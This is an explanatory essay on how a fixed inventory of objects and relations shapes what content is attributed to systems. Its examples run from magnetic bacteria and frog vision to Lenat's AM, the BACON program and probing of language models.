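# Fixed inventories of objects and the attribution of representations to AI systems

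## What it means to describe content with a fixed inventory

People who study minds and machines often describe a physical system by what its states represent. A thermostat has a state that represents the temperature of a room, and a language model may have a pattern of activity that represents Paris. The claim that a system represents a particular thing is an *attribution*. People usually make attributions from an *inventory*, a list of objects, properties and relations that they fix before interpreting the system. Computer scientists call this list an ontology. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the resulting description comes from the system and how much from the list.

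Bacteria that carry tiny magnetic crystals are a simple test case. The crystals line the cell up with the surrounding magnetic field like a compass needle. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* (Kirschvink, 1980) explains that the Earth's field dips into the ground in the northern hemisphere, so a bacterium that swims toward magnetic north also swims down, back to the oxygen-poor mud where it lives. A bar magnet held in the right position can override the Earth's field and make the bacteria swim up instead, into oxygen-rich water that kills them.

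In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske considered whether the bacteria near the magnet are in error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the difficulty. If the inventory lists oxygen-free sediment, a bacterium's alignment means something like "oxygen-free sediment is this way", which is false near the magnet. If the inventory lists local magnetic north, the alignment means "local magnetic north is this way", which is true because the magnet has changed where local north lies. If the inventory lists the Earth's own magnetic north, the alignment means "the Earth's magnetic north is this way", which is false near the magnet, as the sediment reading is. But if someone ships a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where the field points up out of the ground, swimming north leads it away from the sediment. The sediment reading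 is then false, while the reading about the Earth's magnetic north is true.

| Situation | "Oxygen-free sediment is this way" | "The Earth's magnetic north is this way" | "Local magnetic north is this way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home pond, northern hemisphere | true | true | true |
| Bar magnet draws the bacterium up | false | false | true |
| Same bacterium, southern pond | false | true | true |

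Real bacteria are more complicated because they also respond to oxygen directly. In *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) grew populations that mostly swam north or mostly swam south, and measured how densely each gathered in the low-oxygen band of a glass capillary. When a population's preferred direction did not suit the applied field, the peak density of its band was 70 to 75% lower. A mutant strain without magnets formed similar bands under either field. Magnetic steering therefore helps the cells find low oxygen, which gives some support to the oxygen description. But it helps by way of the local field, so any natural selection for tracking low oxygen was also selection for tracking the field. The direct oxygen sense doesn't decide between the two descriptions either, because, as Dretske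 saw, if a creature detects a thing by two routes, one can still say that its state represents whatever sets off either route.

The philosopher Karl Bergman would accept the result. He holds that some representations really are *indeterminate*, meaning that several incompatible attributions fit all the evidence, and that this is no more catastrophic for a theory of content than vagueness is.

### Content, vehicle and error

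The *intentional content* of a state is what the state is about and how it presents things as being, so that it can be right or wrong. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as the alignment of the bacterium, a pattern of firing in a brain, or a string of bits. People can agree about the vehicle in the bacterium's case and still disagree about the content. The two are easy to confuse in machine learning. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content.

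The *truth conditions* of a content are how the world must be for the content to be true. *Misrepresentation* occurs when the world is not that way. The Stanford entry on mental content describes a person who glimpses some crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is a state of the person's brain, the content is *cat*, and the target, which is what the state is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper. The error is the mismatch between target and content.

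Many philosophers treat the capacity for error as a test of whether something represents at all. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, so it fails the test. The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. If both cats and crumpled paper cause a state, then on this theory its content is *cat or crumpled paper*, and there is no error when paper causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

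Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a stricter standard for the kind of representation that most theories of cognition aim to explain. The failure must count as a failure within the system's own organization, not just in the judgment of an outside observer. The bacterium probably does not meet this standard, because only the person with the magnet counts its death as a mistake about oxygen. Wu allows that weaker notions of representation have their uses, and much of the work on neural networks relies on them.

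### The formal picture

The standard way to write down an inventory comes from a 1987 AI textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, restates it as a structure ⟨D, R⟩, where D is a set of objects and R is a set of relations on those objects. An interpretation function I assigns a member of D to each name in a vocabulary and a member of R to each predicate.

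The textbook's own example is a few blocks on a table. Suppose that block a sits on b, b sits on c, and c sits on the table. Then:

- D = {a, b, c}
- *on* = {(a, b), (b, c)}
- *above* = {(a, b), (b, c), (a, c)}
- *table* = {c}

Suppose a robot has internal symbols s₁, s₂ and P, and stores the string P(s₁, s₂). Let I(s₁) = a, I(s₂) = b and I(P) = *on*. The string is true exactly when the pair (I(s₁), I(s₂)) belongs to I(P), that is, when (a, b) belongs to *on*. It does, so the string is true. If someone lifts a off the stack and the robot keeps the string, the robot misrepresents the blocks.

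Guarino repairs a flaw in this version. If *on* is just a list of pairs, moving a block gives a different list and so, strictly, a different relation. The list records one state of affairs but leaves out what "on" means. Guarino therefore defines a conceptual relation as a function that takes each possible arrangement of the blocks and returns the list of pairs that holds in it. This gives the robot's string proper truth conditions. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, counting only what stands on what, and the truth conditions of P(s₁, s₂) are the three in which a sits directly on b.

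Suppose instead that I(P) = *above*. The string is now true in four arrangements, the same three plus the one where c is between a and b. The two interpretations agree in 12 of the 13 arrangements. An observer who never sees the other arrangement has no grounds for preferring either interpretation, and the same is true of the bacterium in its home pond.

The structure also leaves open what sort of things its objects are. Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta (1994), in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments*, point out that the blocks example does not settle whether a, b and c are physical objects or regions of space. The world also does not determine what goes into D and what goes into R. In *Ontologies and Knowledge-Based Systems* (2010), a chapter of an AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth use the example of a red parcel, a. One can write the fact that it is red as red(a), which treats redness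 as a property, or as color(a, red), which treats the color red as an individual and allows the query "What color is a?" Both express the same fact about the parcel, but the second adds an object to D.

Truth conditions don't capture every difference of this kind. Guarino concedes that "triangle" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible world, so the method treats them as one relation, even though having three angles and having three sides seem like different properties.

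### Why people fix the inventory first

Without an interpretation function, P(s₁, s₂) is just a mark in a machine and can't be true or false. Once someone fixes D, R and I, the string has truth conditions, and anyone can use them to judge whether it is wrong. This matters to engineers in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* describes how different programmers let the use of a symbol change over time until the software misbehaves. Agreeing on an inventory helps prevent this and lets separate systems exchange data.

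A fixed inventory also explains how contents combine. Three names and one two-place relation yield nine sentences. A hundred names and ten such relations yield 100,000, and the truth conditions of all of them follow from 110 assignments, one for each name and relation. A list of the concepts active in a system doesn't show how they combine. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

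Finally, the attribution becomes testable. If the robot's string means that a is on b, then a robot whose goal is to lift b alone should move a first in all three relevant arrangements. Without such predictions, an attribution would be hard to distinguish from a figure of speech.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about inventories tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the world has a single correct inventory, whether the system uses an inventory, and whether the person describing the system needs one.

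*Does the world have a single inventory?* Some builders of scientific databases think that an ontology should list only what exists according to the best current science. Fabry, Barton and Ethier (2025), in *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, contrast this realist approach with that of Genesereth and Nilsson, for whom an object is "anything about which we want to say something", unicorns included. On this more permissive approach, an inventory can be useful even if nobody claims it is the only one. Realism alone would not settle whether the bacterium represents oxygen or magnetic fields, because both exist.

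Some systems plainly use a fixed inventory. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from rules that human specialists supplied, ran on an explicit stock of symbols and definitions. It is much less plausible that human minds use one. Fabry and colleagues report an argument by Fabian Neuhaus that if concepts were functions from possible worlds to sets of objects, a brain would have to hold information about every possible situation. People can also know that birches and aspens are different kinds of tree without being able to tell them apart, so they have no reliable way of sorting trees into the two sets. Neuhaus concludes that such structures are good tools for modeling how people classify things, but that people don't have them in their heads.

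Anyone who describes a content has to use some terms. Chalmers argues that this is harmless, since one can describe a system with propositions even if nothing inside it resembles a sentence. A mouse's map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate, and a theorist can specify its content as a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds. Some contents may not fit any existing human language, in which case Chalmers would invent new notation. On this view, a theorist who says that a bacterium represents oxygen needs the concept of oxygen, but the bacterium does not. Philosophers develop this idea under the name "nonconceptual content".

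This seems a good answer to the objection that using propositions treats every system as if it reasoned logically. But it doesn't help us choose between propositions, and there are three candidates in the bacterium's case.

### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles behind most theories of what determines a state's content. Under the *information principle*, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Under the *use principle*, it depends on how the state affects further processing and behavior.

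The usual measure of information is mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, whereas representation normally goes one way. Things can also carry information about what they don't represent. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets and not the ink because the traveler uses it to get around the streets.

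For this reason Yetman combines the two principles. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behavior. For the bacterium, the result depends on the meaning of "robust", which Yetman explains as insensitivity to minor disturbances. If a bar magnet is placed nearby, the bacterium still swims along the local magnetic field but no longer finds low oxygen. This favors the magnetic description only if a bar magnet counts as a minor disturbance for a pond bacterium, which the describer must decide.

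Both principles have counterparts in experiments on neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen variable from the activations. To probe for cats, a researcher shows the network pictures with and without cats, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on new pictures, the activations carry information about cats. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see its effects downstream. If strengthening the "cat" pattern in a language model makes the model talk about cats, that is evidence about use.

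Researchers can probe for whole propositions in the same way. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues gave language models short texts about miniature worlds, such as one with a chest and a key. They used probes to try to recover from the activations whether propositions such as contains(chest, key) were true, false or undetermined at each point in the text. This applies the ⟨D, R⟩ picture directly to a network, with the chest and the key in D and containment in R. According to Chalmers, the probes succeeded in certain areas of the network, which at least suggests that those areas represent the propositions.

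*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind some probing research, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from the model's activations. Some philosophical theories would support a generous reading of what a successful probe shows. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if representing means carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

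But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives a strong reason for caution. Pimentel and colleagues show that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, on the mild assumption that different sentences yield different activations. Processing can't add information about the property, and under this assumption it loses none. So the information principle alone gives no more reason to say that the network represents grammar than to say that the printed page does. One could reply that what matters is how easily a simple probe can extract the property, and most probes are simple. But Pimentel and colleagues reject the restriction to simple probes and recommend using the best probe available.

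The problem gets worse as models grow. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties increases with model size. They conclude that an attribution also has to identify the vehicle and explain its causal role, which calls for interventions. Theories based on use have limits too, since they often leave many indeterminacies, as Chalmers acknowledges.

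In all of these experiments, the researcher chooses the variable, such as *cat* or contains(chest, key), before looking for it in the network. A positive result may therefore partly reflect the researcher's assumptions. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls it an inscription error to read such assumptions back from the results as if they were discoveries.

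## A discovery program and the error of reading back one's own assumptions

Smith introduced the term "inscription error" in his book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) for cases where theorists write their own assumptions into a computer system and later mistake them for findings. In *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (1999), a review of the book, Toribio gives a computer program called AM as a good example of the error.

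AM, a discovery program from the mid-1970s, started with no concept of number. Within hours it had produced the concept of prime numbers and two famous statements about them: every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Whether AM discovered these things depends on how much arithmetic its author had already built into it.

### How AM worked

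Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his doctoral thesis at Stanford (Lenat 1976). It begins with 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, such as union, deletion and equality. Each concept is a record with about 25 slots, such as "Definitions", "Examples", "Generalizations" and "Worth". Most slots start empty. All the program does is choose a slot and try to fill it, using 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat wrote by hand.

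The program keeps possible tasks on a list called the agenda. Any heuristic that proposes a task must attach reasons for it. The program converts these reasons into a rating and runs the highest-rated task. While a task runs, heuristics can fill slots, propose further tasks or create new concepts.

Numbers came out of this process early. One task was to find examples of equal sets, so AM tested random pairs of objects, and hardly any were equal. One of its heuristics was to try a more general version of any concept whose examples are very rare, and one such version of equality was "has the same length as". AM built the natural numbers on that relation.

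Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, prints part of a later run, when the program already had multiplication and a function that lists a number's divisors. Following a heuristic to look at extreme cases, AM collected numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 examples with two divisors, such as 13, and 11 with three, such as 49. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. The pattern is real, because a number with exactly three divisors must be the square of a prime p, with divisors 1, p and p². AM raised the ratings of the concepts involved. The user then typed an instruction to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

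Toribio mistakenly describes AM as a program designed to prove theorems. Lenat's thesis states that AM "was not designed to prove anything", and the 1979 article repeats that it had no proof capabilities. AM looked for regularities among examples and printed them as conjectures. The difference matters because anyone can check a proof without knowing what the program's author took its internal states to mean, whereas the claim that AM discovered prime numbers depends on reading a certain piece of code as the concept of a prime. In this run, the user supplied that reading.

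Still, the results were not a trick of labeling. In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, and mathematicians already knew about half of them. A blind search through possible definitions would do far worse. Lenat also denied tuning the heuristics to produce particular results. The rules that led AM to unique factorization when it broke numbers into products also led it to Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers when it broke numbers into sums. After Lenat added some concepts from plane geometry, the same program arrived at parallel lines and similar triangles. Nobody had written "prime" or "parallel" into the program, so something else has to explain the high yield.

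### What the notation supplied

In a 1979 article, Lenat presented AM as a demonstration that a few hundred general heuristic rules are enough to guide mathematical research. He also reported that the rules became less effective as AM's concepts moved further from the ones it had started with. He attributed this to the program's inability to invent new heuristics.

Lenat then tried to build a program that could invent them, and the attempt changed his explanation of AM's success. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes AM as a program that made new concepts by making small changes to the code that defined old ones. The code was in LISP, a programming language that its designer, John McCarthy, had tied closely to the foundations of mathematics. As a result, a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often gave the code for another useful one.

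The move from equality to number shows how this can happen. In LISP, one can define equality for two lists as follows:

1. If both lists are empty, they match.
2. If only one of them is empty, they do not match.
3. Otherwise, they match if their first elements are the same and the rest of one list matches the rest of the other.

The lists (a b) and (a c) fail this test because b and c differ. Deleting only the requirement that the first elements be the same turns the test for identical lists into a test for equal length. The procedure then strips one element at a time from each list and succeeds if both run out together, so (a b) matches (a c) and (x y) but not (x y z).

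Arithmetic follows almost as easily. AM at first represented a number in unary, as a row of identical marks, so joining two rows adds the numbers. Lenat reports that addition arose as the counterpart of union, which was one of the starting concepts.

Suppose Lenat had instead stored each set as a row of ones and zeros, with one place for every possible member. The three-step definition would still work as a test of equality. But all the rows would be equally long, so the same deletion would produce a relation that holds between any two sets, regardless of how many members they have. The two versions start from the same concept and make the same edit, and differ only in notation.

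Lenat made his own comparison by applying AM's editing operations to heuristics, which he had also written in LISP. The new heuristics were almost always useless and often worse than useless. For AM's successor, EURISKO, he devised another language that spread the content of a heuristic over dozens of small slots instead of one large lump of code. After that, small changes usually produced meaningful rules again. The change of notation shouldn't have helped so much if the only problem were that heuristics are harder to improve than definitions in set theory.

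Lenat and John Seely Brown developed this explanation in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They granted that any system that generates enough short LISP programs will generate some that an observer can interpret as equally sophisticated mathematics. They found this interesting in itself and a good reason to look for other languages with the same property.

An inventory can be a programming language rather than a list of objects. LISP has no entry for "prime number", but it determines which concepts can be reached from others in one small step. Lenat's early reading of AM was an inscription error to the extent that it credited general heuristics with results that came from how LISP arranges concepts.

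Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, had the more basic complaint that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They warned that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail, even though the program's output lends the theory credibility. Some of AM's published rules do use terms like "structurally similar" without defining them. Another rule raises the priority of any concept the user has recently mentioned, so the user who typed "Primes" may also have steered the program toward primes. According to Lenat, AM worked alone while a human watched and occasionally renamed things. It should now be possible to check his account, because AM's code turned up in public archives in 2023, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

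### Kepler's law from two columns

BACON, a series of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, is a cleaner case because you can follow the whole discovery by hand. BACON searched tables of numbers for laws. Its best-known success was finding Kepler's third law, that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to orbit the sun.

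BACON needs only three of its rules to find Kepler's third law. If two columns rise together, it adds a column for their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it adds a column for their product. If a column is nearly constant, it reports a law. The table below applies these rules to three planets, with distance from the sun in multiples of the Earth's distance and orbital period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
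|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies it by D/P to get D³/P², which is constant to within about 0.3%.

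David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that the programmers had given BACON only the data it needed, whereas Kepler had to find the relevant quantities among many that were irrelevant, misleading or wrong.

The two columns do contain a lot of astronomy. The distances are average distances from the sun, since the actual distance varies along each orbit, and the times are how long each planet takes to circle the sun. An observer on Earth more directly sees how long a planet takes to return to the same position in the sky relative to the sun, which is 0.317 years for Mercury, 2.135 for Mars and 1.092 for Jupiter. If these numbers go into column P, then P rises and then falls as D increases, so neither the ratio rule nor the product rule applies and the search stops at the first step. Someone who calculated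 D³/P² anyway would get about 0.58, 0.78 and 118 for the three planets.

In BACON's defense, Kepler also inherited a sun-centered picture, from Copernicus, and he had distances and periods when he found the third law. The exponents 3 and 2 weren't in the data, and finding them is not trivial for people. When Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave 14 people the same kind of data without saying what the numbers measured, four found the law. It seems fair to credit BACON with finding the exponents and the programmers with supplying the knowledge that distance and period belong together, whereas saying "BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law" credits the program with both.

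### Smith's argument against assuming objects

Smith thinks the problem with AM and BACON is much more general than people claiming too much for their programs. On his view, any theory of intentionality that takes objects for granted makes an inscription error, however careful its author is. Toribio reconstructs the argument in detail.

Toribio's argument starts with computers, which many theorists hope to use to explain intentionality, or how mental states come to be about things. But people build and use computers to represent things, and what makes something a particular program or representation depends on those practices as well as on the machine's physical structure. Toribio compares this to a chess queen, which is a queen because of its role in the game, whatever it is made of. A theory that explains intentionality through computation therefore relies on what it is meant to explain.

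Smith argues that we cannot find these objects in physics, because physics describes fields that vary from place to place, and no physical law marks off one stretch of the world as a single table. Something in the world supports our talk of a table, but people count it as one thing because they need such units to calculate and to act. The philosopher Don Ross does not accept Smith's project as a basis for metaphysics, but his *A flexible, sloppy blob?* (2023) takes a similar view of the physics. Particles are the nearest thing to objects in fundamental physics, but they are excitations of fields and lose their individuality through quantum entanglement.

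Smith concludes that no scientifically acceptable theory of intentionality can presume the existence or identity of any individual object. Such a theory cannot take tables or planets for granted, nor the division between a subject that represents and the object it represents, and it must explain how that division arises.

Smith's positive account centers on *registration*, his word for finding the world to contain objects, properties and other structure. Adrian Cussins holds a related view. Registration is like perception, except that one can register something absent, and this difference is the key to Smith's account.

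He illustrates it with an imaginary plant. An ordinary sunflower turns with the sun because sunlight drives the turning. A "super-sunflower" keeps turning when the sun disappears, so it is better placed than ordinary sunflowers when the sun comes back. Some mechanism in the plant has to keep pace with the sun without light to steer it, and that mechanism can fail. For example, the sun moves across the sky at about 15 degrees an hour, so a plant that turns at 14 degrees an hour will be three degrees off after three hours of cloud.

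Smith thinks this break in contact makes error possible. It also creates an asymmetry, because the sun moves as it always did and only the plant has to adjust to stay aligned. Smith thinks subjects and objects emerge from more complicated episodes of this kind, in which one part of the world compensates for disturbances and so comes to treat another part as a single, lasting thing.

By this standard, the magnetic bacterium of the previous section merely tracks, because it steers by a field that never goes away. Smith's account therefore separates tracking from representing, which simple theories based on correlation don't do. It is less helpful in saying what a state represents. The super-sunflower's position might mean "the sun is this way" or "light will next come from this way". If the plant is in a dark shed whose only lamp is in a fixed corner, the first can be true while the second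 is false. The plant's capacity for error doesn't determine which description to use.

### Toribio's objection and Smith's fallback

When Smith describes how subjects and objects arise, he avoids those words and calls the two parts of the world that will become them the "s-region" and the "o-region". Toribio replies that starting with these two regions still commits Smith to an inventory of two items, even if an s-region is less than a full subject.

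She strengthens the point by comparing Smith's view to dynamical systems theory, which describes how a set of variables changes over time. The variables are the dimensions of a *state space*, and each point in the space is one possible state of the whole system. An *attractor* is a state or pattern that the system settles into from many starting points. Smith's objects resemble attractors, since on his account they emerge from an interaction without anyone putting them there. But a system can have an attractor only after someone has fixed the dimensions of its state space.

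The ordinary sunflower can serve as an example. Let φ be the direction of the sun and θ the direction of the flower, and suppose that the flower turns faster the further behind it is:

dθ/dt = k(φ − θ)

If the sun moves at a constant rate ω, the gap g = φ − θ satisfies dg/dt = ω − kg. The gap grows when it is smaller than ω/k and shrinks when it is larger, so it settles at ω/k. With ω at 15 degrees an hour and k at 3 per hour, the flower ends up five degrees behind the sun, wherever it started.

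The five-degree lag emerges without anyone having written it in by hand, as Smith wants objects to emerge. But φ and θ are already the directions of a sun and a flower. A modeler who instead recorded the light at each point in a field and the water pressure at each point in a stem would be working in a different space, and might never find a pattern that corresponds to a flower following the sun.

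Toribio remarks that dynamical systems researchers can make such choices and Smith can't, because he has banned them. The objection defeats the ban in its strict form, but it doesn't show that all starting points assume equally much. Measuring light at every point in a field assumes much less than starting with a list of objects that includes "sun".

She also doubts that Smith can explain how concepts work in language and inference. To reason about objects and properties, a system needs them to stay stable from one thought to the next, but on Smith's account they are unstable and depend on context. Fixed inventories do well here because a short list of assignments can determine the truth conditions of thousands of sentences.

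Smith's "principle of irreduction" asks theorists, ideally, to assume nothing. If that proves impossible, they must declare each assumption and say "where one bought it", what it cost and how it got into the theory. Toribio thinks this part of Smith's approach may survive even if the metaphysics doesn't.

The advice to declare one's assumptions is certainly easier to follow. BACON's programmers could have declared that their columns came from Copernican astronomy, but then they could not have claimed that the program had chosen the right quantities. In 1983, seven years after his thesis, Lenat published more or less this kind of account of AM. Researchers can also replace an assumption and check which results still hold, as with the rows of ones and zeros or the periods seen from Earth.

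The fallback still allows many uses of fixed inventories. Ross discusses databases whose designers fix general categories so that different medical AI systems can exchange data, and suggests that the aim of such work is to let machines share concepts with their human users. The inventory in these databases is openly the users' own. According to Ross, the error would be to assume that a system itself uses a state to represent some object just because a designer can interpret the state that way.

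### Language models and inherited objects

Smith returned to the subject in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), writing that dividing the world into discrete objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence ...". The symbolic AI of earlier decades had treated it as a premise by giving programs ready-made objects and properties.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, considers this "excruciatingly true" of language models. She thinks they rest entirely on the achievements of human intelligence, because they learn from text in which people have already divided up the world. She also thinks that AI lacks the kind of world model that lets people work out what to do in new situations, and that it can't yet deal reliably with things outside its training.

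The claim about new situations is hard to defend in such a general form. Models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person at least a day. Mitchell could call this *reckoning*, Smith's term for calculation without judgment, as she does with earlier successes in competition mathematics and coding. That would mean reckoning is enough for a great deal of work on new problems.

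These achievements don't show where a model's objects come from. AM also produced real mathematics, and much of it came from LISP. Even when a model's proof is correct, we can't tell from it what the model's internal states represent.

Unlike AM, a language model doesn't start with 115 concepts that have labeled slots. Its designers fix a vocabulary of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and train the model to predict the next one. The training text reflects human decisions about which things deserve names, but any internal states the model uses to track those things have to develop during training. For example, researchers have used probes to recover the state of the board from a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. So the model's internal organization needn't be a copy of someone's list, even though Mitchell is right that people supplied the material.

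Ross cites Daniel Dennett's observation that no individual person builds an ontology from scratch either, because natural selection and culture supply a rich one. Ross thinks this misses Smith's purpose, which is to help designers avoid inscription errors, not to imitate biology. But Dennett's point does weaken Mitchell's contrast, because if a ready-made division of the world counted against language models, it would also count against children.

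Mitchell and Smith have a separate argument that doesn't depend on inheritance. In 2019 Smith held that a system registers an object as an object only if being right or wrong matters to the system itself and it takes itself to be a knower. The super-sunflower can be wrong about the sun, but it surely doesn't take itself to be a knower, so this standard demands far more than the capacity for error. Mitchell believes that chatbots don't meet it because they have no self for which anything is at stake, though she presents this as her own view and not as an established result. Changing the inventory wouldn't help settle this, because whether a system cares about being right is a different question from which objects it represents.

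### Assuming that the system represents

Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, the source of the strict standard for error in the previous section, raises a problem that comes before the choice of inventory. Wu argues that theories of content can help explain what the states of a representing system mean, but that their explanations of how a physical system comes to represent anything rely on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent.

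Yetman's account illustrates the difficulty. It requires a system to be able to exploit the information a state carries. If "exploit" just means that the information makes a difference to what the system does, an ordinary sunflower exploits information about the sun, and representation is very common. If it means using the state as information about the sun, the account assumes the ability it was meant to explain. Smith's super-sunflower raises the same question, because he describes its mechanism as "striving" to stay aligned and puts the word in quotation marks.

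Toribio points out that Dennett, Robert Cummins and others had already noticed in the 1970s and 1980s that it is circular to explain intentional properties by appeal to parts that have such properties themselves. One possible reply is that representation comes in degrees, so a theory can begin with mere tracking and add capacities one at a time. That would avoid the circularity only if the theorist can describe each added capacity without using words like "strive" and "exploit" in their full sense.

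## What a frog's visual cells represent

Biologists do have a description of this kind for part of the frog's visual system, because they can measure what makes a cell fire before anyone interprets the firing. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibers in the optic nerve of leopard frogs. Their results became a standard test for theories of content.

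Earlier researchers had tested the frog's eye mainly with small spots of light, and had sorted its fibers by whether they fire when a light comes on, when it goes off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that this choice of stimulus limited what anyone could find. They imagined a man who watches the sky and reports to a weather station in code. An outsider who tried to learn the code by flashing lights at him would fail, because his code words stand for things like clouds.

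They held the frog's eye at the center of a gray metal hemisphere 14 inches across and used magnets to move objects around the inside. They found four main kinds of fiber:

- *Contrast detectors* fire when a sharp edge enters a small part of the view, and keep firing if it stays there.
- *Convexity detectors* fire at small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline.
- *Moving-edge detectors* fire at any edge that moves.
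- *Dimming detectors* fire when a large area gets darker.

The convexity detectors seemed the most remarkable. A fiber that covered an area about 7° across did not respond to a dark square 8° wide if the square came in edge first, but responded well if a corner came in first. It responded best to an object about half as wide as that area. When the experimenters waved a color photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, the fiber did nothing. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did nothing when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

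A spot of light is a poor way to find these fibers, because they don't respond to changes in general lighting and barely respond to objects brighter than their background. Experiments that used the older list of stimuli were therefore likely to identify fewer cell types.

Lettvin and colleagues' rule was to name each fiber after the quality that excites it most, which gave one type the name "convexity detector". They were also tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" The two names come from different inventories, one of shapes and movements and the other of things frogs eat. The frog's behavior doesn't show which name is better. A frog will leap at almost any small moving object, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

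### Worms and cardboard stripes

Later recordings showed that no type of cell in the retina of frogs or toads responds only to prey. The German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert looked further along the visual pathway, in the brains of toads.

Ewert first moved black cardboard shapes past a toad at constant speed and counted how many times in 30 seconds it tried to catch them. He started with a small square and stretched it, using lengths from 2.5 to 40 millimeters. The toad hunted more, up to a limit, when he stretched the square along its direction of travel, and less when he stretched it across that direction. In effect, toads treat a stripe as prey if it travels lengthwise, like a worm, and ignore the same stripe if it travels broadside.

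Ewert and colleagues then recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye. The firing of one class, the T5.2 cells, closely matched the toad's behavior. When a 2.5 by 20 millimeter stripe moved lengthwise, a T5.2 cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned toward it. When the stripe moved at right angles to its length, the cell hardly fired and the toad did not hunt. The stripe had the same area and darkness both times, so the cell must have been responding to its shape in relation to its movement.

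The researchers then destroyed a neighboring region, the pretectum, which normally inhibits these cells. Afterward, the cell also fired strongly at the broadside stripe, and the toad turned toward it.

### What would count as a mistake

Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog in which a single internal state makes the tongue snap out. The main candidates for its content are *fly*, *frog food*, *small dark moving thing* and a certain pattern on the retina. The table shows whether each candidate would be true or false when different things trigger the state.

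| What sets off the state | Fly | Frog food | Small dark moving thing | Retinal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly passes | true | true | true | true |
| An edible beetle passes | false | true | true | true |
| Someone throws a pellet past the frog | false | false | true | true |
| A projector casts a fly's image into the eye | false | false | false | true |
| An electrode stimulates the cell in the dark | false | false | false | false |

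A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it if the state means *fly* or *frog food*, but if the state means *small dark moving thing*, the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't edible. The philosopher Frances Egan (2014) adds other candidates in *How to think about mental content*, including "fly or BB" (a BB is an air-gun pellet), which makes the frog's representation of the pellet correct by definition.

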